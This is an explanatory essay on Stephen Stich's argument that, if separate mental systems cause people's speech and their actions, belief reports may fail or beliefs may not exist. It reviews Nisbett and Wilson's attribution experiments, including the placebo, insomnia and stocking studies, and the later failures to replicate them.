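# Whether separate causes of speech and action undermine reports of what people believe

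## What is a report of a belief supposed to tell us?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has toward anything they take to be true, including ordinary facts such as that they have a head or that there is a mug on the desk. People learn what others believe largely by asking them, and opinion surveys do the same on a larger scale. Anyone who relies on the answers makes the same-state assumption, which is that the same state produces a person's sincere statements and guides their actions. In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that experiments had put this assumption in doubt, and that if it is false, beliefs might not exist. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what a belief is and on what people report when they report one.

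### Explaining people by what they believe

Suppose a woman looks out of the window, says "It's going to rain", and takes an umbrella. A neighbour could explain this by saying that she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. But she must also believe that an umbrella keeps water off. Someone who enjoys getting wet could agree with her about the weather and leave the umbrella at home. So the belief about rain explains the action only together with other beliefs and at least one desire.

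Each of these states represents something, unlike a sneeze, which also moves her body. Her belief represents rain as coming, and her desire represents a dry walk as something she wants. The content of a state is what follows the word "that" in a full description of it, as in "she believes *that it will rain*." People can have different attitudes to the same content. A farmer may hope that it will rain, and a couple planning an outdoor wedding may fear that it will. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes.

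The neighbour's explanation is just as good if the woman is thinking about her bus, rather than rain, as she locks the door. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, distinguish occurrent beliefs, which a person is thinking about at the time, from standing beliefs, which she has stored and can call up. So a person who answers a question about her beliefs must often retrieve something she was not thinking about until she was asked.

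Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and similar states. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, describe it as a network of principles that amounts to a sort of common-sense theory. Calling it a theory implies that it could be false. The word is also a little strange because, as Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?*, ordinary people don't think they are applying a theory when they explain what others do, and still less when they report their own beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft find that writers have used "folk psychology" both for a theory stored in people's heads, which they use to predict each other's behaviour, and for the theory implicit in the way people talk about the mind.

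### The work a belief does

Many philosophers are functionalists about belief, which means that they define it by its typical causes and effects. A hard drive is a helpful comparison. It can be made of plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, and what makes it a hard drive is the job it does for the computer. Eric Schwitzgebel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), lists four causal relations that philosophers have often taken to be characteristic of belief. Applied to the umbrella, they run roughly like this:

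- **Inference.** Thinking about propositions one already believes typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. The woman believes that dark clouds from the west bring rain and that there are dark clouds in the west, so she comes to believe that it will rain.
- **Perception.** Attending to something in good conditions typically causes the belief that it has the features it can be seen to have. She looks at the sky and comes to believe that it is dark.
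- **Action.** Believing that an act would bring about some result, together with a desire for that result and no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to act. She believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry, she wants to stay dry, and she forms the intention to take it.
- **Sincere assertion.** Believing something typically leads a person to assert it, when conditions favour saying what one thinks. She says that it's going to rain.

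Other writers credit this list to the philosopher Brian Loar, who in 1981 spelled out the functional role of belief, which few functionalists had done. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, presents all four roles as a summary of Loar's account. Schwitzgebel reports only that Loar emphasised versions of the perception and action roles over inference and assertion. The difference matters because an account that defines belief more by action than by assertion is weakened less if assertion turns out to have causes of its own.

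If beliefs typically lead to both sincere assertions and actions, an observer can also find out what somebody believes by listening to them or by watching them. Jenson draws this conclusion and adds that these are the only objective ways now available to detect beliefs. That is plausible only if "watching" covers everything a person does, chooses or undergoes apart from what they say, including reaction times and how fast they fall asleep.

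Listening to what people say and watching what they do can each miss beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives several examples. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet about it, so listening would have missed the belief. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, and watching him for a lifetime might never reveal it, though one question would. A person who has just become paralysed can expect rain but be unable to fetch an umbrella. Inferring beliefs from actions also requires a guess about desires. An umbrella in the hand is evidence that the person carrying it expects rain only if she isn't carrying it for some other reason, such as returning it to a friend.

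When an observer can use both methods, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. Jenson compares this to a traveller in the desert who sees a shimmer and touches the water before concluding that it is not a mirage. Sight and touch agree because the water affects both. Likewise, if the woman's words and her reaching for the umbrella both point to a belief about rain, the natural explanation is that one belief produced both. This explanation relies on the same-state assumption. If her words and her action had separate causes, their agreement would need another explanation.

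If speech and action have separate causes, how much trouble that makes depends on one's theory of belief. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, in a form that can guide reasoning and action. Many of them picture a single store, the "belief box", which supplies both speech and action, so it would be awkward for them to discover that the two have separate sources. Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern in what a person does, says and feels, or would do, say and feel in other circumstances. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare this view to how we think of personality traits, since someone can be extraverted without a single inner state making her so. A dispositionalist can therefore accept that several mechanisms produce the pattern, as long as there is still a pattern.

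### Asserting, reporting and explaining

The woman with the umbrella might say any of these:

- "It's going to rain."
- "I think it's going to rain."
- "I took the umbrella because I thought it was going to rain."

The plain assertion is about the weather, so it is false if the day is dry. The statement beginning "I think" is a content report, a statement of what one believes, wants or feels. It is true if she has the belief, whether or not it rains. The statement about the umbrella is a causal report, which gives a reason why one did, chose or felt something. It is true only if she had the belief and the belief led her to take the umbrella.

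Assertions and content reports tend to go together. It would be bizarre to say "It's going to rain, but I don't believe it is", and a listener who hears a sincere assertion can usually infer the belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also observe that people often use "I believe that" to signal either strong, faith-like conviction or uncertainty, so much of what looks like a report on the speaker's mind is really a qualified remark about the world. Still, assertions and reports require different abilities. A speaker needs an opinion about rain to assert that it will rain, but to report that she thinks so, she also needs the concept of an opinion. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) discusses, has pointed to evidence that children learn to ascribe beliefs to themselves no earlier than to other people.

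The gap between content reports and causal reports is wider, and more of the later argument depends on it. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella every morning, whatever the weather, and took it today out of habit, though she does think it will rain. If she says she took it because she thinks it will rain, her content report is true but her causal report is false. She could make this mistake every day and still always be right about what she thinks.

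Evidence that people explain their actions badly does not by itself show that they misreport their beliefs. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, summarises Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument as the claim that people typically lack introspective access to the processes that generate their judgments and actions. Taken at face value, that claim is about reports of causes. Extending it to reports of what people believe requires a further argument, which writers do not always supply. Jenson, for instance, treats people's explanations for choosing a pair of stockings in one experiment as a direct indication of what they believed about the stockings.

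The separation has a limit. Taking her umbrella out of habit once doesn't undermine the claim that the woman believes it will rain. But if nothing she professed ever affected what she did, nothing would fill the action role, and it would be hard to say why her professed opinions should count as beliefs. Fred Dretske, whom Jenson quotes, held that an inner structure whose content has nothing to do with its effect on behaviour may be a representation but isn't a belief. Enough failures of the right kind in causal reports could therefore begin to cast doubt on the beliefs themselves. Much of the dispute is about how many failures that would take, and of what kind.

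### Introspection and confabulation

When the woman says what she thinks, she seems to have a source of information that her neighbour lacks. Introspection is whatever process lets people know their own current mental states in a way that others can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, the process must at minimum produce judgments that are about mental matters and not directly about the outside world, that concern only one's own mind, and that concern what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned it that way.

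The condition about time already separates many causal reports from introspection. If the woman explains in the evening why she took the umbrella in the morning, she is relying on memory, and probably on inference about what a person like her would have been thinking. Few philosophers today would base the case for privileged self-knowledge on knowledge of causes. Privileged self-knowledge also need not be infallible. The same entry compares it to looking into a kaleidoscope. The person looking is the obvious one to ask which colour dominates, but she may get it wrong because she is dazzled, or because she is colour-blind and doesn't know it. Not every philosopher accepts the comparison, but it illustrates the respectable position that content reports are good evidence and open to correction.

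Confabulation is giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour without noticing that one has made it up. Unlike a liar, the speaker believes the explanation. People who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion sometimes confabulate. Suppose a hypnotist has told a man to pick up an umbrella when a bell rings. He picks it up, and when somebody asks him why, he answers that it looked like rain. His explanation of why he picked it up is a confabulation, but he may still believe that it looks like rain.

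### Whether there is anything to report

Eliminativism is the view that beliefs, or some other class of mental states, do not exist. Its defenders often compare belief with phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off but that turned out not to exist. Stich and Ravenscroft break the usual case for eliminativism into four claims: "belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory; that theory is seriously mistaken; a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs and desires; and beliefs and desires do not exist. They rightly complain that it is unclear how a theory's being mistaken shows that the things it describes do not exist, since people have held wildly false theories about the stars, which do exist.

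Eliminativists also differ in how much they want to remove. Jenson would drop belief from cognitive science but leave everyday talk of belief alone, and does not argue for dropping every other propositional attitude.

A story that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956, and that Stich and Ravenscroft retell, challenges the idea that people know they have beliefs because they can report them. Sellars imagined a community with no words for inner states, in which a genius named Jones proposes that people's utterances are the end of a process that begins with silent inner speech. Jones teaches the others to apply the theory to one another, and later to themselves without first checking their own behaviour. He trains them by applauding when "I am thinking that *p*" fits what they do and frowning when it doesn't. They would then talk about their thoughts much as we do, and would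 feel that they had privileged access to them. Yet any one of their reports could be mistaken, and if Jones's theory were bad enough, all of them would be. Nobody supposes that our own language arose this way, but if the story is even coherent, a sincere content report does not guarantee that there is a belief behind it.

The remaining questions are whether content-bearing states of the kind folk psychology describes exist and whether people's reports are good evidence of them. If there are no beliefs, reports cannot be evidence of any, but beliefs could exist even if reports were poor evidence of them. Most current theories of belief allow that infants and animals have beliefs, so a dog could believe there is food behind a screen without reporting anything.

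## How does the argument from separate causes run?

People, unlike dogs, can be asked what they believe, which raises the question of whether their answers and their actions have the same source. Stich took up this question in the last chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, where he asked whether it could turn out that there are no such things as beliefs. He thought it could, and that some experiments in social psychology already suggested it.

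Most of the book concerns a different objection to belief, which Stich later summarised in *Replies to Critics*. He argued that descriptions of what people believe are vague, shift with the context and depend on who gives them, so they are a poor way for a science of behaviour to classify mental states. The separate-causes argument is about how the mind works rather than how we describe beliefs, so it would be no weaker if everyone could describe beliefs exactly.

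### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Folk psychology includes the same-state assumption: the state that leads a person to assert sincerely that *p* is the same state that guides her nonverbal behaviour.
2. This assumption is empirical. A mind could work differently, so experiments could show the assumption to be false.
3. Experiments suggest that one system produces what people say about themselves and that another, largely independent system produces their nonverbal behaviour.
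4. If so, neither system's states fit the concept of belief, because the states in one do not guide action and the states in the other do not produce speech.

Stich was inclined to conclude that if speech and action draw on separate systems, there are no beliefs.

An example in Stich's (1979) *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* shows why he thought folk psychology assumes that the same beliefs and desires cause both what people say and what they do. A man who has watched his wife stock the refrigerator with beer later says "I think I'd like a beer" and goes to get one. We naturally suppose that one desire led him both to make the remark and to get up, and that the belief that took him to the refrigerator is the one he would express if asked where the beer was. If a separate system had produced his remarks, we could not learn from them why he went to the kitchen.

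Jenson reports an objection from the philosophers Hannan and Wilkes, who hold that everyday talk of belief does not treat beliefs as separate inner causes of behaviour. If they are right, people expect the man's words and actions to fit together but have no opinion about what inside him makes them fit. Philosophers would then have added the same-state assumption themselves. This seems too generous to folk psychology, since "he went to the refrigerator because he thought there was beer in it" sounds like a claim about a cause. But ordinary people have never had to consider whether one cause or two lie behind what a person says and does.

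It is easier to accept that the assumption is empirical. In his 1979 paper, Stich already held that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires involves an empirical claim that could be false. He considered the possibility that a sophisticated theory of how the mind processes information would contain nothing we could comfortably identify with a store of beliefs or a store of desires. The 1983 argument describes one way this could happen.

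The experiments are the most disputed part of the argument. Stich drew on experiments in which a manipulation seemed to change what people did without a matching change in what they said about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article, which belongs to the same line of research, discussed the proposal that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

The same-state assumption covers every sincere assertion, including "It's going to rain" and "The beer is in the refrigerator," but the experiments concern only what people say about themselves. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) noted that toddlers can often agree that something is the case when they cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?", although he thought the two abilities are probably closely connected in normal adults. Still, a person could have a special system for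 describing herself and also have ordinary beliefs about rain and beer that produce both her remarks about them and her actions. To conclude that there are no beliefs, Stich needs the separation between the causes of speech and action to extend to assertions about the world.

### One store or two

Jenson reproduces a well-known diagram of the single "belief box", which Shaun Nichols and Stich published in 2003. In the diagram, perception and inference add beliefs to the box. Beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which directs the systems that control the body. There is no separate route for speech, so talking is one more kind of behaviour. Twenty years earlier, Stich had suggested that the mind might not work like this at all.

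On the alternative picture, one store feeds speech and another feeds movements, choices and bodily reactions. Both can receive information from the same eyes and ears, so they will often agree. When the woman with the umbrella sees dark clouds, a state in the verbal store leads her to say that it's going to rain, and a state in the nonverbal store leads her to reach for the umbrella. An observer who didn't know about the two stores would say that she believed it would rain.

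| | One store | Two stores |
|---|---|---|
| What leads her to say "It's going to rain" | Her belief that it will rain | A state in the verbal store |
| What leads her to take the umbrella | The same belief, with a desire to stay dry | A state in the nonverbal store, with whatever motivates action there |
| Why her words and actions usually agree | They have the same source | Both stores usually receive the same information |
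| What happens when a stored state changes | Speech and action both change | Speech changes, or action changes, or both do, depending on which store the change reaches |
| What a mismatch indicates | Something interfered, such as a lie, a stronger desire or a lapse of memory | The two stores differ |

Suppose a radio forecast now persuades her that the clouds will pass. If she has a single store, she should stop saying that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home, as long as her desires stay the same, she means what she says and she doesn't forget. If she has two stores, the forecast might reach only the verbal one. She would then sincerely say that it will stay dry, but take the umbrella anyway. Some other influence might reach only the nonverbal store, and she would then leave the umbrella behind while still predicting rain.

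Everyday agreement between words and actions cannot show which picture is right, because both predict it. An experimenter has to change either the words or the actions and see whether the other changes too. But a single mismatch would not refute the one-store picture. Stich noted in 1979 that people, like dogs, sometimes fail to use what they believe because it slips their mind, and a woman who takes her umbrella on a day she thinks will be dry may just be absent-minded. The two-store picture is compatible with any combination of words and actions unless somebody says in advance which store a given manipulation will affect. An experiment therefore supports it only if the experimenter predicted the mismatch and can exclude ordinary explanations such as absent-mindedness.

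### Why neither store would hold beliefs

Even if the experiments showed that there are two stores, someone could reply that one contains the person's beliefs and the other contains something else. Stich's 1978 paper is useful here because in it he tried to say what distinguishes beliefs from other states that carry information.

Stich used the term "subdoxastic states" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. A person who hears a sentence of her own language can usually tell at once whether it is grammatical, but she can't say how she knows. Her mind presumably stores information about the grammar, but it seems wrong to say that she believes the rules. Stich's second example came from the vision researcher Bela Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one pattern sideways, people saw that part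 in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the size of the shift, but people noticed only the depth and had no opinion about the shift or its size.

The last example was harder to classify. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not identify any difference between the two. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thought the question would prompt them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she has believed all along.

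He concluded that beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack:

- **Access.** In normal conditions an adult who believes that *p* can say so when somebody asks, and can become conscious of it.
- **Integration.** A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones, whereas a subdoxastic state can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

Suppose, to adapt one of Stich's examples, that a student believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose too that the part of her mind that processes language stores that rule. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she cannot use the stored rule in her reasoning. A linguist who believed that English had the rule would probably draw the conclusion at once.

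The verbal store does well on these tests. Its states are the ones a person can report and be conscious of, and she can presumably reason from them. The states in the nonverbal store fail the test of access, but it is less clear whether they fail the test of integration. Stich thought of subdoxastic states as belonging to small systems with special purposes, such as judging depth. A store that guided nearly everything a person did would need to combine information about weather, umbrellas, buses and much else. Its states could be well integrated with each other but cut off from the ones she can talk about.

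If access and integration were all that mattered, the natural conclusion would be that the verbal store contains a person's beliefs and that something else controls her actions. People would have beliefs and could report them accurately, but the reports would be of little use for predicting what they would do. Stich did not draw this conclusion in 1983 because in folk psychology beliefs also guide action, which the verbal states would not do. The nonverbal states would influence action, but they would lack the access that beliefs are supposed to have.

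Another of Stich's examples is meant to show that being able to say something is not enough for believing it. He based the example, a woman he called Mrs. T, on a real case. The assassination of President McKinley had shocked her in her youth, and in old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, she could still answer "He was assassinated" when asked what had happened to McKinley, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that we would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated. He used the case to argue that what we take someone to believe depends on the rest of what she believes, though he acknowledges in his replies to critics that not everyone shares his verdict. If he was right about Mrs. T, a state can produce the right words without being the belief that those words would normally express.

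Having two stores also raises the problem of which state to call the belief. People normally attribute beliefs with an embedded sentence, as Stich observes in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, an earlier chapter of the 1983 book. We say that the woman believes *that it will rain*. With two stores, she might have two states that fit this sentence equally well, one that causes her words and one that causes her to reach for the umbrella. Stich thought nothing would make one of them, rather than the other, the belief that it will rain. If the stores conflicted, there would likewise be no answer to what she really believed.

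A defender of belief might compare the nonverbal states to the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, which people also cannot report. In 1978 Stich was willing to count such states as beliefs if some mechanism was blocking access to them. He was much more reluctant to accept beliefs that were by their nature closed to consciousness. In the two-store picture, the nonverbal store never had a route to speech, so no mechanism is blocking one.

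### The strong conclusion and the weak one

The strong conclusion is that there are no beliefs. A weaker one is that people's reports are no evidence of the states that guide their actions. The two claims need different premises, and either could be true without the other.

Both require that speech and action have different sources. The strong conclusion also requires that a state cannot be a belief unless it contributes to both speech and action, and that if nothing fits the concept of belief, we should say that beliefs do not exist. How often the two stores agree makes no difference. Even if a woman's words and actions always matched, Stich could say that she had two states where folk psychology leads us to expect one.

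The weak conclusion depends on how often the two stores agree. If the same clouds reliably put both stores into matching states, her saying that it will rain is excellent evidence that she will take the umbrella, even though the state that causes her words has no effect on her hand. To show that her reports are no evidence, the argument must establish that the verbal store does not vary with the nonverbal one, which is a much stronger claim than that the two are distinct. But the weak conclusion does not require any view about what counts as a belief.

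The separate-causes argument could show that there are no beliefs and still leave many states with content in place. If there are two stores, each presumably contains states that represent the world. Otherwise it would be hard to explain how the nonverbal store leads someone to take an umbrella on the right days. In the 1978 paper, Stich held that a state represents that *p* when it resembles the belief that *p* in some relevant way, such as in its usual causes or the inferences it takes part in. By that standard, subdoxastic states represent things too.

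### Is the same-state assumption part of what "belief" means?

People once defined atoms as indivisible. When physicists learned to split them, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that atoms don't exist. When chemists abandoned the theory of phlogiston, by contrast, they concluded that there was no such substance. The strong conclusion depends on whether finding two stores would be more like splitting the atom or more like abandoning phlogiston.

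Horgan and Woodward divide folk psychology into a set of principles and a claim about existence. The principles have the form "if someone believes this and wants that, then she will do such and such." The claim about existence is that people generally do have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. The principles could all be true even if nobody believed anything, just as it is true that any unicorn has one horn even though there are no unicorns. Now take the principle that any belief contributes both to what a person says and to what she does. If this is part of what we mean by "belief", finding two stores would show that there are no beliefs, and the principle would still be true in the way the statement about unicorns is. If it is a generalisation about beliefs, finding two stores would show that the generalisation is false, but there would still be beliefs.

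Stich's earlier papers give some support to each reading. In 1978 he called it "quite central" to our concept of belief that people normally have access to what they believe, but he described this access as characteristic of typical beliefs in normal adults and allowed for exceptions. In 1979 he wrote that we should not be surprised if a mature theory contradicted some feature of folk psychology, and that animals have beliefs provided the everyday theory is a tolerable first approximation. Dogs don't talk, so anyone who thinks they have beliefs must accept that a state can be a belief without producing speech. They can require at most that a creature that does talk expresses the same beliefs that guide its actions.

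This more limited requirement seems closer to something usually true of belief than to part of its definition. We already accept many exceptions to it. For example, we still say that people have beliefs when they act out of habit or can't put what they know into words. It is harder to know what to say about someone whose speech and actions always had separate causes. One option would be to decide that there are two kinds of belief, much as mineralogists recognised two kinds of jade when they discovered that the word covered two different minerals. Jewellers still use the word. Stich preferred to say that neither kind of state would be a belief, but the two-store picture does not require that conclusion.

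His evidence on this point was also weak. In his replies to critics, he says that for much of the 1983 book he relied on his own intuitions about imaginary cases and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. He has since come to doubt this method because philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. That doubt also applies to his judgment about the two stores. Surveys of how people attribute beliefs would be better evidence.

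### Stich's retreat in 1996

By the time of his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich no longer thought that eliminativists had established their conclusion. According to Jenson, Stich argued that the step from "folk psychology is badly mistaken" to "there are no beliefs" depends on which theory of reference is correct, that is, on what makes a word pick out one thing rather than another, or nothing at all. People's intuitions about reference vary so much that it is hard to tell which theory is correct.

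The step looks reasonable on a description theory, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, wrote that "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from its place in a commonsense theory. A description theory then implies that the word refers to nothing if nothing comes close to fitting that commonsense theory. As Jenson notes, Stich and the philosopher William Lycan both pointed out that the older arguments for eliminativism fail without a description theory.

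Other philosophers hold that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use, particularly on what caused people to use it as they did. That would explain how people with false theories about the stars could still be talking about the stars. On this causal theory, "belief" could refer to states that folk psychology describes badly, but the theory would not determine which states. For centuries people have used the word in response to both what others say and what others do, so if there are two stores, the word's history connects it with both.

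Stich came to doubt that there is a single correct theory of reference that could settle the matter. In 1996 he suggested that linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science might each need a somewhat different notion of reference, and that some of these fields might need more than one. If so, "belief" could refer to something in one sense of "refer" and to nothing in another.

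He also changed his mind about whether science has a use for beliefs, which is a separate issue. In 1983 he had concluded that the everyday notion of content has no place in scientific psychology. In 1996 he wrote that the question was still open, and he later admitted that he had never clearly explained why he had changed his view. In his replies to critics, Stich goes further, pointing to successful research on how people form beliefs and preferences and how children come to understand other minds. Much of this research refers frequently to beliefs and desires, though he warns that these psychologists may turn out not to be using the everyday notions. Even if science did drop belief, showing that there are no beliefs would take a further argument, and Stich and Ravenscroft remark that explicit arguments of that kind are not easy to find.

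The retreat over reference leaves most of the separate-causes argument intact. It gives no reason to think that speech and action have the same source, or that a state which influenced only one of them would fit the everyday concept of belief very well. It removes only the inference from a poor fit to the claim that beliefs do not exist. Jenson has since tried to reach a similar conclusion without any theory of reference, by arguing from conflicts between ways of measuring belief. The weaker conclusion, that reports are no evidence of the states that guide action, depends on whether the experiments reveal two systems and how often those systems disagree, not on what the word "belief" refers to.

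## What did the experiments behind the argument find?

The experiments belong to research on attribution, which is how people decide what caused their feelings or actions. This decision can affect how bad a symptom seems. Someone whose hands shake before a speech will probably be more upset if she blames cowardice than if she blames strong coffee. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tested this idea by giving people misleading explanations of their symptoms and recording what they did next. When asked, hardly anyone whose behaviour changed could describe the reasoning that had changed it, though most of the psychologists had assumed they could.

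### Blaming the pill

In 1966 Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, and then asked them to take a series of electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. According to *Interpersonal Simulation of an Attribution Experiment*, the experimenters told some people that the pill would cause bodily symptoms that go with pain, namely palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. They told others that it would cause different symptoms. They also made some people more afraid than others.

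Nisbett and Schachter expected the pill to work like this:

1. The shock makes a person's heart pound and her hands shake.
2. She expects the pill to do that, so she puts the symptoms down to the pill.
3. She therefore takes them as weaker evidence that the shock is painful or frightening.
4. She accepts stronger shocks before she asks to stop.

Nisbett and Wilson report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people who could blame the pill took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shock. An interviewer then asked the 12 people who could blame the pill why they had taken more shock than average. They typically didn't know, or guessed at a reason such as having got used to shocks while building radios as teenagers. Only three said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting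 and thought many others would reason that way, but didn't think they had done so themselves.

A reader commenting on Yvain's *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the few people who noticed such an influence could account for the whole difference between the groups. They probably could not here, because if the other nine took no more current than the comparison group, the three who noticed would have had to average about thirteen times that group's level to produce a fourfold difference.

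In 1970 Michael Storms and Nisbett tried a similar pill on insomniacs. For two nights the insomniacs noted when they went to bed and when they fell asleep. For the next two nights, those in the experimental groups took a placebo 15 minutes before going to bed. Storms and Nisbett told one group that it would cause a rapid heartbeat, irregular breathing, warmth and alertness, which are the usual symptoms of insomnia. They told another group that it would have the opposite effects.

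Storms and Nisbett predicted that an "arousing" pill would help insomniacs fall asleep, contrary to what one would expect. An insomniac in bed notices that she is alert and her heart is beating fast. She normally takes this as a sign of how much her work or love life is troubling her, and the thought arouses her further. If she can blame a pill, she worries less and falls asleep sooner. If she has taken a "relaxing" pill and is still as alert as ever, she concludes that her worries must be unusually serious, and she lies awake longer. As predicted, people with the "arousing" pill reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, and people with the "relaxing" pill reported taking 42% longer. The control group did not change.

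The insomniacs explained the change in other ways. Those who had slept better said that they always slept better later in the week, that an exam had gone well, or that trouble with a roommate or girlfriend was clearing up. Nearly all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it.

Nisbett and Wilson favour the view that the pill changes a person's sleep through an inference she makes without being aware of it, which is why she denies making it. What she has heard about the pill and what she feels in her body together make her less alarmed, so she falls asleep. She can notice that she slept well, but she has no memory of the inference when an interviewer asks her why. She therefore looks for something that would plausibly help a person sleep, such as the end of an exam.

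It is also possible that she never made the inference. Nisbett and Wilson reply that her explanation would still be wrong, because something about the instructions must have caused the difference between the groups, whatever happened in people's heads, and nobody mentioned the instructions. This is a fair reply about causal reports, but it does not help show that a hidden state guided what people did. If there was no inference, the people who denied making one were right.

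### Trouble with the pill studies

The insomnia experiment is the best known of the attribution studies that aimed to help people with a problem, and other psychologists soon failed to repeat its result. Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, studied 42 insomniacs using a measure of sleep they considered more accurate. They treated one group like the original "arousal" group. These people showed an ordinary placebo reaction, in which the pill affected them as they had been told it would, and they did not fall asleep faster. A group that also received a strong justification for taking the pills did not show this reaction.

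Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, recruited 48 paid insomniacs aged 17 to 58. They expected the reverse effect when they described the pill as acting on arousal, and an ordinary effect when they described it as acting directly on how quickly people fall asleep. They found the ordinary effect with both descriptions, and concluded that their results and Kellogg and Baron's called the reliability of the reverse effect into question. In 1978, Hefler and Lisman also reported failing to find the reverse effect. According to Mind Hacks' *Reverse psychology in a pill* (2009), the suggestion by 1983 was that the effect holds only for insomniacs who obsessively monitor themselves. If so, it is limited evidence for a claim about how human minds work in general.

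These failures weaken Stich's argument more than finding no effect would have. If the pill has an ordinary placebo effect, a woman who believes it will keep her alert can say so, and she then lies awake. What she says matches how she sleeps, as the same-state assumption predicts.

Even the original result is poor evidence about nonverbal behaviour, because Storms and Nisbett relied on the insomniacs to say when they had fallen asleep. The experiment therefore compares what people said about how long they lay awake with what they said about why. Insomniacs tend to overestimate how long they take to fall asleep, compared with laboratory recordings. Placebos may also affect reported and measured sleep differently. Fratello, Curcio and colleagues (2005), in *Can an inert sleeping pill affect sleep?*, ran their experiment because two reviews of clinical trials had pointed to such a difference.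 The pills in the 1970 experiment could therefore have changed what people said about their sleep without changing how they slept.

The shock experiment has a better measure, since the experimenters could read the strength of the current from a dial. But people who expect a pounding heart may be calmer when it comes just because they knew it was coming, which would also explain the result. Calvert-Boyanowski and Leventhal, in *The role of information in attenuating behavioral responses to stress*, tested this with 80 female undergraduates. They described either symptoms of arousal or irrelevant symptoms, and attributed them either to a noise or to the threat of shock. The women who had heard about the symptoms of arousal made less effort to avoid the shock, whichever cause the experimenters had named. So the forewarning itself may have had the effect. If it also explains the 1966 results,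 participants were wrong to deny that the instructions had influenced them but right to deny that they had blamed the pill.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson recognised that experiments with fake pills and electric shocks might mislead people in ways that everyday life does not, so they ran a series of small studies of ordinary judgments. The most famous came about partly by accident, when they were trying without success to influence shoppers by changing the smell of garments and noticed that the garments' position on the table made a difference.

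Under the guise of a consumer survey, an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. If position had made no difference, about 13 people should have chosen each pair. Instead, people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. (The 1977 article does not give the share for each position.) When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When he asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at him. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right.

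Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the influence because they didn't want to look foolish. They also say they don't know why the effect occurs, but suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing what they see first.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued more generally in 1978 that participants in studies like these could not observe the effects that Nisbett and Wilson expected them to report. The effect of position appears only when one compares many people's choices. Each shopper made only one choice, and she could not see what she would have done if the pairs had been in a different order.

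The difficulty is clearest in another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. They asked 81 students to memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. A student who said he had thought of Tide because his mother used it may well have been right. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many students each pair had influenced. Depending on the pair, the number who reported an influence when asked directly ranged from none to 244% of the estimate. This is strong evidence that students as a group could not tell which pairs had affected them, but it does not show that any particular student was wrong.

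In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that the interviewers in the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. A shopper who works from left to right will probably compare each pair with the best so far. If she tends to favour the more recent of two pairs that seem equally good, she will often end up with the last one. Position then influences her choice only by determining the order of her comparisons. She bases her decision on how good the stockings seem, and she tells the interviewer so.

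*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a rereading published in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a related point from the theory of introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused a mental process, such as making a decision, with the psychological causes of that process. Introspection might make a shopper aware of making a decision but not of what caused her to decide as she did. The paper also argues that the sceptics treat introspection as if it were reasoning or looking back at the past, which is what a person does when she answers an interviewer's "why?" after the event.

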